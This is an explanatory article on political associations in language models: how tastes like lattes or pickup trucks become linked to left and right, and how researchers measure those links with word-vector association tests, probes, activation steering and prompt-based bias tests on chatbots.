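# Political associations in language models and their spread to non-political topics

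## How everyday words and tastes come to carry a political leaning

Political associations in language models are links that the models learn between ordinary things, such as a drink, a band or a city, and the political left or right. A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large amount of human text. The people who wrote that text have habits that correlate somewhat with their politics, and they also joke and complain about each other's habits. A model trained on the text can therefore learn to associate the word "latte" with one political side, even though nobody set out to teach it that. Researchers want to know how strong these associations are and whether they affect answers on non-political subjects. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and uses a single left-right scale, so it may not apply to countries with many parties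 or other political divisions.

### Tastes and votes

Before the 2004 presidential primaries, the conservative Club for Growth ran a television advertisement telling the Democrat Howard Dean to take his "latte-drinking, sushi-eating, Volvo-driving" freak show back to Vermont. The sociologists DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) used the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans, to check whether such stereotypes had any basis, and found that many did. Liberals preferred blues, reggae and jazz, while conservatives preferred gospel and country. Conservatives were more likely to think that a child could have made modern art. Liberals were more likely to read horoscopes, which is harder to explain.

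In *Why do liberals drink lattes?* (2015), a journal article, DellaPosta and colleagues proposed that tastes and politics become linked through social contact. People seek out others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, and they copy the people they spend time with. Suppose that by accident slightly more liberals than conservatives in a town drink lattes. Latte-drinking liberals have a little more in common with one another, so they see more of each other, and friends who lack one of the two traits pick it up. The group becomes more alike, which draws its members closer still. In a computer simulation, agents following these two rules ended up with aligned opinions on matters that had no intrinsic connection, and the loop greatly amplified even a tiny initial demographic influence. On this account, a taste needs no logical link to an ideology to become associated with it. Other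 possible explanations are a natural affinity between each taste and each ideology, or a third factor, such as age or class, behind both. However, demographic traits left much of the pattern unexplained in the article's statistical models, and 14,436 statistically significant correlations would need a great many separate explanations.

A simulation shows only that the loop would be enough. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, looked for it in two experiments with 4,581 Democrats and Republicans. They divided the participants in each experiment among ten separate "worlds" and asked them to judge up to 20 unfamiliar statements, on matters such as robot lawyers. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had so far agreed more with a statement. In the first experiment, the parties differed by about 8 to 10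 percentage points without that information and by 21 to 29 points with it. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that agreed more in one world agreed less in another. The later split correlated much more strongly with the views of the first ten people to answer (0.67) than with the split among people who answered independently (0.18). The researchers chose statements on which few people held views and asked everyone to answer as a Democrat or as a Republican, so the design favours arbitrary alignment. Still, it demonstrates that a partisan divide that looks deep-rooted can arise by chance.

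The link between lattes and liberalism may not be an accident. The 2015 article by DellaPosta and colleagues could not test the claim in its title, but Mutz and Rao (2018) did so with a national survey in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*. Among coffee drinkers, 16% of liberals and 9% of conservatives preferred a latte. The number of Starbucks shops nearby, income and gender all predicted latte drinking, but none of them reduced the link with ideology. When Mutz and Rao accounted for nationalism, measured by how far people thought American culture superior, the coefficient for liberalism fell from 0.08 to 0.01. They concluded that conservatives tend to avoid a drink with a foreign name, an explanation similar to one that DellaPosta and colleagues had dismissed as a comedian's joke. The test is not decisive, because nationalism and conservatism are so closely related that adjusting for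 one may remove much of the other.

Geography also links everyday tastes to politics. Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, counted 22 million vehicles in street photographs of 200 American cities. A city with more sedans than pickup trucks had an 88% chance of voting Democratic, and a city with more pickups had an 82% chance of voting Republican. These figures describe cities, and an individual pickup driver may vote either way. Sports teams show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Pan, Lin and Luo (2020), in *Do Sports and Politics Mix?*, scored the candidate preferences of politically engaged Twitter users who followed Texan basketball teams. Donald Trump's share was 43% among followers of the Houston Rockets and 32% among followers of the San Antonio Spurs, a gap the researchers attributed to where each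 team's fans live.

Race, age and education also matter, particularly at the extremes. *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook* (Ruch, Zhang and Macy, 2022) found that the most liberal-looking interests on Facebook included Black musicians and performers, some with a following that was 97.9% liberal. A performer whose fans are mostly Black will look liberal because Black users lean that way. When the researchers compared fans with other members of their own demographic groups, political alignment moved 27% towards the centre, and electric cars and liberal satire replaced the performers among the most liberal interests. Whatever the cause, the performer's name will appear in liberal contexts in a language model's training text, so a "left-wing" leaning found in the model may be a leaning about race, region or class.

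Most of these correlations are modest. Even among the liberal coffee drinkers in Mutz and Rao's study, 84% chose something other than a latte. According to Columbia Business School, most consumer brands fall within a 60–40 split, although the outdoor retailer Cabela's leans 84% Republican. Ruch and colleagues describe a *New York Times* quiz that showed readers the inside of strangers' refrigerators and asked whether the owner supported Trump or Biden. Across 4.3 million guesses, readers were right 52% of the time.

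### From tastes to text

Language models learn from text, which records people's beliefs about each other's tastes as readily as their actual habits. *Politicultural Linking* (Scaduto, 2025), a review of 53 mostly American studies, distinguishes "alignment", a real correlation between a political trait and an apolitical one, from an "association", a correlation that people perceive. Alignment can produce associations, but media portrayals can also produce them where no alignment exists. Some of the research Scaduto cites finds that these perceptions are close to the truth, while other research finds that people exaggerate. The University of New Hampshire's *Research reveals we overestimate how much politics affect others' preferences* describes five studies in which participants consistently overestimated how much political cues swayed other people's choices of songs, paintings or gifts.

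The gap could be wide for "latte". Mutz and Rao cite a 2017 count that found someone used the phrase "latte liberal" on social media about once a minute. A program that learned only from such posts would link lattes to liberals much more strongly than the difference between 16% and 9% justifies.

Ordinary self-descriptions also carry a political leaning, even without stereotypes. Essig and DellaPosta (2024), in *Partisan styles of self-presentation in U.S. Twitter bios*, analysed 677,132 Twitter biographies. They merged openly partisan words into one "liberal" and one "conservative" label, then measured how closely every other word was associated with each. "Husband" and "christian" were associated with the conservative label, and "music" and "equal" with the liberal one. They then took the biographies of the 11,073 users who had declared a side and removed the openly partisan words. A simple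 classifier still sorted 74% of the held-out biographies correctly. People who announce their politics in a biography are under 2% of the sample and probably more partisan in style than the rest, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to everyone.

### Learning from context

Essig and DellaPosta counted which words occur together, and early language systems learned from much the same information. Such a system gives every word a list of numbers, called a word vector, that starts out random. In the common "skip-gram" method, the system takes a word, predicts the words around it, and adjusts the numbers when the prediction is poor. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar numbers. The vector for "latte" becomes similar to those for "cappuccino" and "espresso", because all three words appear with cups, milk and baristas. If "latte" also appears with "liberal", "Volvo" and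 "elite" more often than "espresso" does, the same adjustments move its numbers a little towards those words, because the method does not distinguish political associations from associations with coffee.

Philosophers and linguists distinguish a word's denotation, the thing it refers to, from its connotation, what else it conveys. "Undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" refer to the same people, but an American listener can usually guess the party of a politician who uses either. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, showed that word vectors mix denotation and connotation. They trained vectors on speeches in the US Congress and labelled each word with the party that used it most. For words with a strong partisan skew, 76% of the ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same party. They then trained a neural network to split each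 vector into a denotation part and a connotation part. In one version, the share of same-party neighbours in the denotation part fell to 59%, while the share from the same policy topic rose from 35% to 53%. The two can therefore be partly separated, at least in political speech, where every sentence comes with a party label.

Webson and colleagues treated connotation as a matter of who uses a phrase, though they acknowledge that it covers much more. The people who use a phrase and the people it describes can have opposite politics. The Club for Growth's advertisement was conservative speech, so a count by speaker would move "latte-drinking" to the right, even though a reader, or a model that has learned which people the phrase describes, would place it on the left.

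### Layers, activations and later training

A modern language model also starts with a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), but then revises it through a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's numbers using the tokens that came before. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's numbers into a probability for every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly changes the model's weights to make that token more likely in future. The weights are the billions of stored numbers that determine what each layer computes.

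In "She ordered a latte", any political leaning has to come from the word "latte" itself, and most of what the model has learned about that word concerns coffee. In "latte-sipping elites on the coast", the activations at the later words can combine several weak hints into a strong one. There is some evidence that political information builds up through the layers in this way. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fitted a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the party of members of Congress from their tweets. In the earliest layers, the probe did little better than chance. By layer 14, it could correctly rank a pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, about 92% of the time. Political leaning is easier to detect in politicians' tweets than in a mention of a latte.

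A language model is first trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions with good answers. They also collect human ratings of its answers and adjust the weights so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. Either of these later steps could shift a political leaning, but *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that pre-training datasets contain 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as the datasets used later. Few-shot prompting, in which a user puts a few examples in the prompt, differs from fine-tuning because it doesn't change the weights.

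### Left and right, pleasant and unpleasant

"Valence" has two senses here that are easy to confuse. Political valence is the left or right leaning that a word, thing or topic has through its associations. Evaluative valence is how pleasant or unpleasant those associations are. The Club for Growth's latte is left-leaning and unpleasant, while one in a Portland café review may be left-leaning and delightful. The singer Taylor Swift is an even clearer example of the difference. Writing in Fortune (2026), political scientists report from national surveys that Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to view Swift positively, even after accounting for age and gender. Members of both parties could agree on which side her fans belong to but disagree about whether that is a good thing.

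If a model's training text described left-associated things more favorably, "left" and "pleasant" would point in similar directions inside the model, and a test meant to measure political leaning might measure pleasantness instead. Twitter biographies offer a partial check because people seldom insult themselves in them. People who call themselves "patriot" or "activist" use the word with pride, but the two words fall on opposite political sides.

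### Four claims

Studies of these leanings support claims of four different kinds, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

Webson and colleagues' neighbouring words and Tam's probe both support the most basic claim, that an association exists. Neither result shows whether the model uses the information. Researchers add a probe from outside the model, and it can detect a pattern that has no effect on what the model writes.

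Language models may also be able to use such associations to guess a person's politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two models to name the likely party of people posting on Debate.org and Reddit. The models did better than chance, even on posts outside politics, and reported more confidence when a post contained words such as "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift". But the researchers had asked for a political guess, and a model may ignore the same cues when someone wants a recipe.

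To show that the association affects answers, researchers have to change it and see whether the answers change. Tam pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B left or right along the line the probe had found while the model answered a question about the best places in the US to move to. The model suggested Austin and Portland when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. This is an example of spread, an effect of political associations on a non-political topic. The experiment shows that changing the model's internal leaning can change such an answer, but not how much the leaning affects answers in everyday use.

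How much spread a study finds also depends on what it counts as political. Roughly, a non-political topic is one that involves no party, politician or policy question. Lee and colleagues counted everything outside Debate.org's "Politics" category as general, including arguments about abortion under "Health", though they got similar results after filtering out explicit political content. Tam's prompts with no explicit political content included one about the American Dream. Scaduto classes even veganism as apolitical, reasoning that a vegan may be a climate-change denier with a health complaint.

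The remaining claim is that fine-tuning a model on one subject shifts its answers on others. Suppose a developer trains a model on left-leaning answers about taxes, and it then begins to recommend different music. This might happen because the model already associated left-leaning views on taxes with certain bands. It might equally happen because the model learned a new habit, such as writing in the voice of a particular kind of person, which also changed its music recommendations. The shift in the answers would look the same in both cases.

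## Measuring political leaning in word vectors

Word vectors are the simplest place to look for political associations, because each word has one fixed list of numbers and comparing two lists takes only arithmetic. One common method, the Word Embedding Association Test (an embedding is a word vector), compares groups of words and gives one score for the difference between them. Another, axis projection, draws a line through the vector space from left-associated to right-associated words and finds where any other word falls along it. Both methods describe the text that produced the vectors. A strong association between "latte" and "liberal", for example, means that people wrote about lattes and liberals in similar contexts, but does not show that a chatbot acts on the connection.

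### The association test

The Implicit Association Test, a standard tool in psychology, measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People are much faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the test to word vectors by replacing reaction time with the similarity between two vectors.

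The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it.

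The test needs four lists. Two contain the target words, X and Y, such as 25 flowers and 25 insects. The other two contain the attribute words, A and B, such as 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. The association score of a single target word w is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

A positive score puts "daffodil" closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two groups of targets:

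d = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / (standard deviation of the scores of all the target words)

The division expresses the gap between flowers and insects in units of the spread of the words' scores. The largest possible value is 2, when all the flowers share one score and all the insects share another.

A permutation test estimates how often random grouping would produce such a gap. It pools the 50 target words, splits them into two groups of 25 in every possible way (or a large random sample of them), and computes the difference between the groups' total scores for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger difference than the original groups.

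Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to ready-made vectors of 300 numbers each, which another team had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The vectors associated flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects, with an effect size of 1.50. The effect was 1.53 for musical instruments against weapons, and 1.41 for European American against African American names. The vectors reproduced every human result the researchers tried. The effect sizes resemble those from human experiments (32 people produced an effect of 1.35 for flowers and insects), but they measure something different because the "subjects" are words, not people. A tiny p-value means that very few random regroupings of the same 50 flower and insect words would produce as large a difference. It does not measure how much writers differ from one another.

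All three of these results concern evaluative valence. To measure political valence, a researcher would replace the pleasant and unpleasant words with words for the right and the left. The score would still be relative, so a test of trucks against lattes would give a high score even if trucks leaned far to the right and lattes didn't lean either way.

In the same article, Caliskan and colleagues also scored the word vectors of 50 occupations by how much closer each was to female words than to male ones. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. A political version of this test would compare the leanings of many everyday words with surveys of the people who buy or enjoy the things those words name.

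### A political axis, with an invented example

Researchers build a political axis to find where "latte" falls by itself. They average the vectors of several words for the right, such as "conservative" and "right-leaning", do the same for the left, and subtract the left average from the right one. The resulting vector points from left to right, and the cosine between it and the vector for "latte" is the word's position on the axis. The position is on the left if the cosine is negative and on the right if it is positive. The subtraction cancels out what the two sets of words share, such as the tendency of both "liberal" and "conservative" to appear near "voters" and "senator".

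Suppose word vectors had only two numbers, with "liberal" at (−3, 4) and "conservative" at (3, 4). Subtracting "liberal" from "conservative" gives an axis of (6, 0), and the shared 4 cancels out.

| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with "liberal" | Cosine with "conservative" | Association score | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| latte | (−7, 24) | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.34 | −0.28 |
| truck | (4, 3) | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

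For "latte" and "conservative", the products are −7 × 3 = −21 and 24 × 4 = 96, which sum to 75. The vectors' lengths are 25 and 5, so the cosine is 75/125, or 0.60. The cosine with "liberal" is 117/125, or 0.94, and the difference of −0.34 is the association score. The cosine with the axis is (−7 × 6 + 24 × 0) / (25 × 6), or −0.28. "Latte" is therefore somewhat to the left and "truck" far to the right. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and a drink's political leaning is probably a small part of them.

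The two methods agree here. Each association score is 1.2 times the position on the axis, and this ratio is constant because the vectors for "liberal" and "conservative" are equally long. With real word lists the match is looser, but the methods still tend to give similar results because their algebra is similar.

The example also shows why the association test needs groups of words. With only "truck" on one side and "latte" on the other, the effect size is 2, the maximum, however slightly their scores differ. The permutation test would also have only two possible splits to compare, whereas eight words on each side allow 12,870.

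### Vectors from separate news outlets

Researchers can also use a political axis to compare sources of text. Rozado and al-Gharbi (2021), in *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms*, trained separate vectors for each of 47 American news outlets, using over 10 million articles from 2015 to 2019. They first checked the method on vectors from the *New York Times*. The names of US senators fell towards the correct end of a Republican–Democratic axis, but the positions of car brands on a price axis matched real prices only mildly.

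They then built six political axes for each outlet. One ran between words such as "liberal" and "conservative", and another between the names of the parties. The rest used the names of presidents, senators, journalists and other public figures. The researchers placed 526 words for good and bad personality traits on each axis. If an outlet's good traits fell mostly towards the liberal end and its bad traits towards the conservative end, the outlet got a score favourable to the left.

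Left-leaning outlets tended to associate the left with good traits and the right with bad ones, and right-leaning outlets did the reverse. Outlets rated as centrist had milder associations, closer in direction to those of the left-leaning outlets. Across the 47 outlets, the scores correlated above 0.7 with human ratings of political bias from AllSides, which rates news media. This is a strong correlation for a method that doesn't require anyone to read the articles, and it held on all six axes, even though the axes shared few words. The researchers tried 19 lists of positive and negative words and featured the one that matched the ratings slightly better, but the other 18 gave similar results.

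The ratings are an imperfect standard because they are themselves perceptions. Rozado and al-Gharbi also point out that nobody knows what perfectly neutral coverage would look like. An outlet's vectors may link a party with "dishonest" because the outlet is unfair, or because the party's politicians were caught lying. The associations also change over time. In left-leaning outlets they grew more partisan between 1975 and 2019, though the mix of outlets with online archives changed too. For right-leaning outlets, whose archives begin in 1996, the long-term trend was inconclusive. Vectors trained on the news of one period may therefore measure the leanings of another period inaccurately.

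This study is good evidence that political associations in vectors reflect the politics of the text they came from. It is weaker evidence about non-political words such as "latte". The study placed words describing character on the political axes, so it measured how favourably outlets write about each side. The same mathematics could place foods or bands on those axes, but the correlation with human ratings does not show that their positions would be accurate.

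### The same word in different parties

Researchers can also test whether the left and the right use a word differently, rather than which side the word is on. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, trained one set of vectors on left-wing news outlets and another on right-wing ones, then compared the contexts of related words. They hypothesized that the words whose contexts differ most are the most biased.

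Embedding regression needs much less text than training two full sets of vectors. It computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the existing vectors of the words around it. A regression then estimates how those vectors shift when the speaker belongs to one party rather than the other. The length of the estimated shift measures how differently the parties use the word, and the regression also gives a margin of error. In the supplement to *Embedding Regression*, Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart tried this on speeches in the US Congress during the Obama years. "Climate change" showed the largest difference between the parties and "economy" a small one. The smallest was for "floor", which they had included as a non-political control.

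A large difference in how two parties use a word does not show whether the word leans left or right. One party could use "truck" mostly in speeches about emissions and the other in speeches about jobs, without the word being associated with either party. The method suits words that both parties use often, which makes it less suitable for words like "latte" that members of Congress rarely say.

### Separating what a word means from who says it

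Webson and colleagues used competing classifiers to train the network that splits word vectors into denotation and connotation. One classifier predicts the subject from the denotation part, and another predicts the party. Training rewards the network when the subject classifier succeeds and the party classifier does no better than chance. For the connotation part, training rewards the reverse. Another component must rebuild the original vector from both parts, which discourages the network from discarding information.

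If the separation works, "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" should become more similar in denotation and less similar in connotation. In one version, which used the bill under debate as the subject, the phrases' cosine similarity started at 0.81, rose by 0.03 in the denotation part and fell by only 0.01 in the connotation part. When the researchers used 41 broad policy topics as the subjects instead, denotation similarity fell and connotation similarity rose. The version with bills worked much better for "estate tax" and "death tax", whose similarity rose by 0.05 in denotation and fell by 0.76 in connotation. A third version used a far larger set of speeches, without subject labels. Connotation similarity fell for all 13 pairs of phrases, by 1.28 for the immigration pair, but denotation similarity rose for only five. So the method can find the partisan part of a vector more reliably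 than it can isolate the rest.

When Webson and colleagues trained the network against simple classifiers, a more complex classifier could still recover the information that the network was supposed to have removed, as accurately as if no separation had taken place. A political axis is even simpler than those simple classifiers, so a word that scores zero on it may still have partisan information elsewhere in its vector.

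The researchers also tested the vectors in a search engine they built for news articles, giving it 410 politically slanted queries. With ordinary vectors, 57% of the results for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning sources. With the denotation vectors, the results were almost evenly balanced. However, in a hand check of ten queries, the share of relevant articles among the top ten results fell from 78% to 37%, so some of the balance may have come from worse searching.

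This experiment shows that a leaning in word vectors can affect a program's output. A chatbot does much more with its vectors than this search engine did, so to find out how it uses an association, researchers need other experiments, such as putting association tests into its prompts or looking for political directions in its activations.

### From text to people's attitudes

If word vectors capture associations that people hold, they should predict the results of psychological tests. Caliskan and colleagues compared vectors with ten tests. In *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, Bhatia and Walasek (2023) used 95 tests, with about 200,000 complete responses. The tests covered pairs such as dogs and cats, astrology and science, and the Red Sox and the Yankees. For each pair, they used word vectors to predict which item people would more readily associate with good things,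 and how strongly.

The association test explained 13% of the variation between pairs. Bhatia and Walasek left out the division by the standard deviation because it made effects hard to compare between pairs. For a second predictor, they used 13,915 words that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. They fitted a weighted sum of each word's vector to the ratings, then used the same weights to estimate the pleasantness of "dogs" or "astrology". This explained 26% of the variation. The predictions were much better for tests that had shown participants words (55%) than for tests that had shown them pictures (12%).

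Some of the model's predictions were the reverse of participants' preferences. For example, it put Pepsi ahead of Coke, but participants favoured Coke. Bhatia and Walasek suspect that the vector for "coke" also reflects the drug and the fuel. The same problem arises when measuring the political leaning of everyday things, since a word like "pickup" can mean a vehicle or an informal basketball game.

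The same predictions did worse on openly stated attitudes, with a statistically significant relationship to only three of 11 measures. The best of the three, at 13%, was participants' beliefs about their culture's attitudes. This fits the idea that text records shared cultural associations more than personal preferences. For politics, it suggests that word vectors would indicate which side people associate with "latte" better than they would indicate who drinks lattes. That is an extrapolation, because the study measured evaluative valence and did not place its pairs on a political scale.

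### How far to trust the scores

A measurement of this kind depends on its word lists. Caliskan and colleagues took theirs from earlier psychological studies, so they could not choose words to suit the result. No equally established lists exist for the political leanings of everyday things. A researcher who tests "latte" and "yoga" against "truck" and "hunting" has chosen words that are already stereotypes, so a large effect would mostly confirm that those stereotypes occur in text. The choice of words can matter even for a list of plain good and bad words. The association test performed poorly when Bhatia and Walasek used only the ten most positive and ten most negative words in their ratings, but it explained 20% of the variation when they used the full set.

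The two political sides may also use different words for the same thing. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, observe that a word list containing "immigrant" but not "alien" will miss associations in outlets that prefer "alien". Older kinds of vector have no entry for a listed word that never appears in the text, so the calculation has to leave it out. Two outlets can then receive scores based on different sets of words.

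Rare words are a problem even when they do appear. Rodriguez and colleagues repeated their comparison of the parties with only five documents for each word. When they trained full vectors on this small sample, the ranking reversed, and "floor" and "economy" seemed to divide the parties most. But with embedding regression, "climate change" still had the most statistically significant difference, and the difference for "floor" was not significant. Vectors made from 50 occurrences of a political term had an average cosine similarity of nearly 0.8 with the term's vector from the full text.

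Word frequency can distort a comparison in large collections too. Rodriguez and colleagues cite criticism that cosine scores depend too heavily on the words' relative frequency. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the association test systematically overestimates bias. "Latte" is a much rarer word than "truck", so part of the distance between them on a political axis could come from frequency rather than politics.

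The choice of algorithm can also change the result. Spliethöver and colleagues collected 520,798 articles from 47 American outlets, sorted them into liberal, neutral and conservative groups, and trained four kinds of vectors on each group. They ran association tests for stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and religion. One test measured whether words for Islam had less pleasant associations than words for Christianity. On the same conservative articles, its effect size was 1.18 with vectors designed to ignore word frequency, 0.52 with vectors averaged from the language model BERT, and 0.44 with vectors from a fine-tuned BERT. The standard method, word2vec, gave −0.30. That figure is unreliable because the word2vec vectors barely matched human judgements of word similarity, probably for lack of training text.

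Comparing the two political groups did not solve the problem. With the fine-tuned BERT, the liberal articles had the stronger anti-Islamic association, at 0.87 against 0.44. With the frequency-insensitive vectors, the groups were almost equal. Spliethöver and colleagues had expected the conservative articles to score higher, based on research in psychology, but they had no independent measure of the stereotypes in the articles, so it is hard to say which vectors gave the more accurate result. Their tests concerned social stereotypes, but a political association test uses the same formula and would have the same weakness. We can be more confident in a leaning that appears with several algorithms than in a high score from one. Rozado and al-Gharbi's outlet scores are fairly robust to the choice of word list but less so to the choice of algorithm, because their results for individual outlets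 all came from word2vec.

A word's position on the axis can also reflect the subjects an outlet covers rather than its political leaning. Rozado and al-Gharbi found that "illegal" was close to the conservative end in the vectors of one prominent left-leaning outlet. The outlet may have often accused conservatives of breaking the law, or it may equally have quoted conservatives who were worried about illegal immigration. Either would put the word in the same position, and the researchers caution against reading much into any single word.

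Names are especially prone to this, because a name's vector blends everything written about the person in the training text. Rodriguez and colleagues compared mentions of Donald Trump in the *New York Times* before and after he became president. From 2001 to 2014, the words closest to "Trump" included "condo" and "Taj" (from the Trump Taj Mahal casino). From 2017 to 2020, they included "president" and "impeaching". A single vector trained on both periods would mix the casino owner with the president. A band's vector could also acquire a political leaning from a few weeks of news coverage of its singer endorsing a candidate, whatever the politics of its fans.

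## Word-association and comparison tests on chatbots' answers

Outsiders cannot examine the internal numbers of most commercial chatbots, so they must judge political associations from the chatbots' answers. Because developers train many models to decline questions about which party they prefer, researchers have adapted the idea behind the Implicit Association Test. They give the model a task that is not openly about its opinions and see what it groups together. They have found strong political associations this way, usually more favourable to the left, but the results depend heavily on how they ask the questions and analyse the answers. Few of the tests concern non-political topics.

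### From reaction times to prompts

*Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey of the field by Lin and Li (2025), gives the example of asking a model whether men are better at leadership. The model may reject the premise and warn against gender bias. This answer reflects how developers trained the model to handle sensitive questions, and may hide associations the model learned earlier from ordinary text.

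Reaction time, which the psychological test measures, would be of little use with a chatbot. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, replaced it with a sorting task. Their prompt contains a shuffled list of words, such as "salary", "office", "wedding" and "relatives", and tells the model to write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, after each. A model that associates men with careers will tend to write "Ben" after "salary". The score is:

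score = (share of career words labelled "Ben") + (share of family words labelled "Julia") − 1

A model that follows the stereotype on every word scores 1, and one that reverses it on every word scores −1. If the model labels three of seven career words "Ben" and five of seven family words "Julia", it scores 0.14. A model that writes "Ben" after every word scores 0, so a general preference for one name does not count as a stereotype.

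A researcher could make the test political by replacing the names with "Democrat" and "Republican" and the list with words such as "latte" and "truck". Bai and colleagues instead tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found biased associations even in models that show little bias when asked directly. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same gap in seven models. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories of the sorting task they tended to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

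The format can exaggerate an association. The model has to choose a label for every word, so a slight leaning and a strong one can produce the same answer. It also receives the whole list at once, so if half the words concern work and half concern family, it may use that pattern to give each group its own label.

### Free associations with the two parties

In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) avoided the forced choice by using existing collections of free associations. People and three models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku) had been asked to respond to about 12,000 cue words with the first three words that came to mind. Each cue appeared 100 times. The researchers turned each collection into a network, joining two words if one had come up at least twice in response to the other.

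They then simulated how one word brings others to mind. The simulation starts by placing "activation" on the word "democrat". At each step, half of a word's activation stays on it and the rest spreads to its neighbours, with more going to those with stronger links. The final activation on another word measures how closely it is associated with "democrat" in the network. The researchers repeated the process from "republican" and compared the results for eight emotions, using nearly 1,000 words for each.

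In the human network, words for anger, disgust, fear and sadness were closer to "republican", and words for trust were closer to "democrat". In all three models, the trust words were closer to "republican". Llama 3 reversed the human pattern on all eight emotions, while Haiku was the most neutral.

The contrast over trust depends on how the activations are rescaled. Well-connected words collect more activation wherever the simulation starts, so Abramski and colleagues had to rescale the numbers before comparing them. Dividing by the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) gave the results above, but dividing by the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm) put all eight emotions in the human network closer to "republican", including trust and joy. They thought it odd for people to feel joy and sadness towards the same party, and kept the L1 norm because its results fitted a theory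 of opposing emotions. Their argument is reasonable, but it means they chose the method partly because it gave the human result they expected.

The simulation gives every word in the network an activation level, so the same data could probably show whether "latte" or "truck" is closer to "democrat". For the parties, the researchers analysed only the emotion words.

### Choosing the more plausible sentence

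Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, found a strong association in favour of Democrats. They gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the name of a party or leader, and asked which was more logically plausible. The sentences described either ordinary qualities, such as "administrative prowess" or "questionable morals", or extreme acts, such as rigging a national election. The researchers varied the order of the names and asked each question three times.

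The models matched positive descriptions with the Democrats 600 times and with the Republicans 48 times. They matched negative descriptions with the Republicans 580 times and with the Democrats 43 times. The results for presidents were similar, with a positive association rate of 93.0% for Biden, Obama and Kennedy and 6.2% for Trump, Nixon and George W. Bush.

The Indian results were less one-sided. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party received both the most positive and the most negative associations, particularly from the extreme sentences. Among the prime ministers, Narendra Modi's associations were balanced, Atal Bihari Vajpayee's were more than 70% positive, and Indira and Rajiv Gandhi's were mostly negative. A single left-right scale does not explain this pattern well, since Modi and Vajpayee are from the same party.

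Kumar and colleagues also report "bias rates" of 91.6% to 100%. The rate is the share of questions on which a model named someone all three times instead of refusing. A high rate does not show that a model favors one party, because a model that divided its choices evenly between the parties would also score 100%.

The counts for each party are better evidence, but some of the choices may be correct. One negative description is "multiple legal indictments", and Trump has been indicted several times. Another is involvement in political scandals, and Nixon resigned over one. "Support of marginalized communities" is a positive description, and Democrats apply it to themselves more often than Republicans do. A model that picks the expected name in these cases may be recalling facts or party platforms rather than showing favouritism.

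### Personas, languages and invented people

Other researchers have tested which politics a model expects of different kinds of people. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave eight models the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with two scales, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian). They scored the answers from −1 (fully left or libertarian) to 1 (fully right or authoritarian). When given no persona, every model scored on the economic left, between −0.57 and −0.92.

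The researchers then compared two ways of shifting the answers. In one, they told the model in English to answer as, for example, a "French speaking person", and called any shift an explicit stereotype. In the other, they gave it the questionnaire in French with no persona, and called any shift an implicit stereotype. The table shows some of the larger shifts on the economic scale, where positive numbers mean a move to the right.

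| Model | Language | Shift with persona | Shift with translated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | French | −0.008 | +0.242 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Czech | +0.150 | +0.355 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Czech | +0.258 | +0.492 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Italian | +0.350 | +0.483 |
| Llama 4 | Italian | +0.383 | +0.267 |

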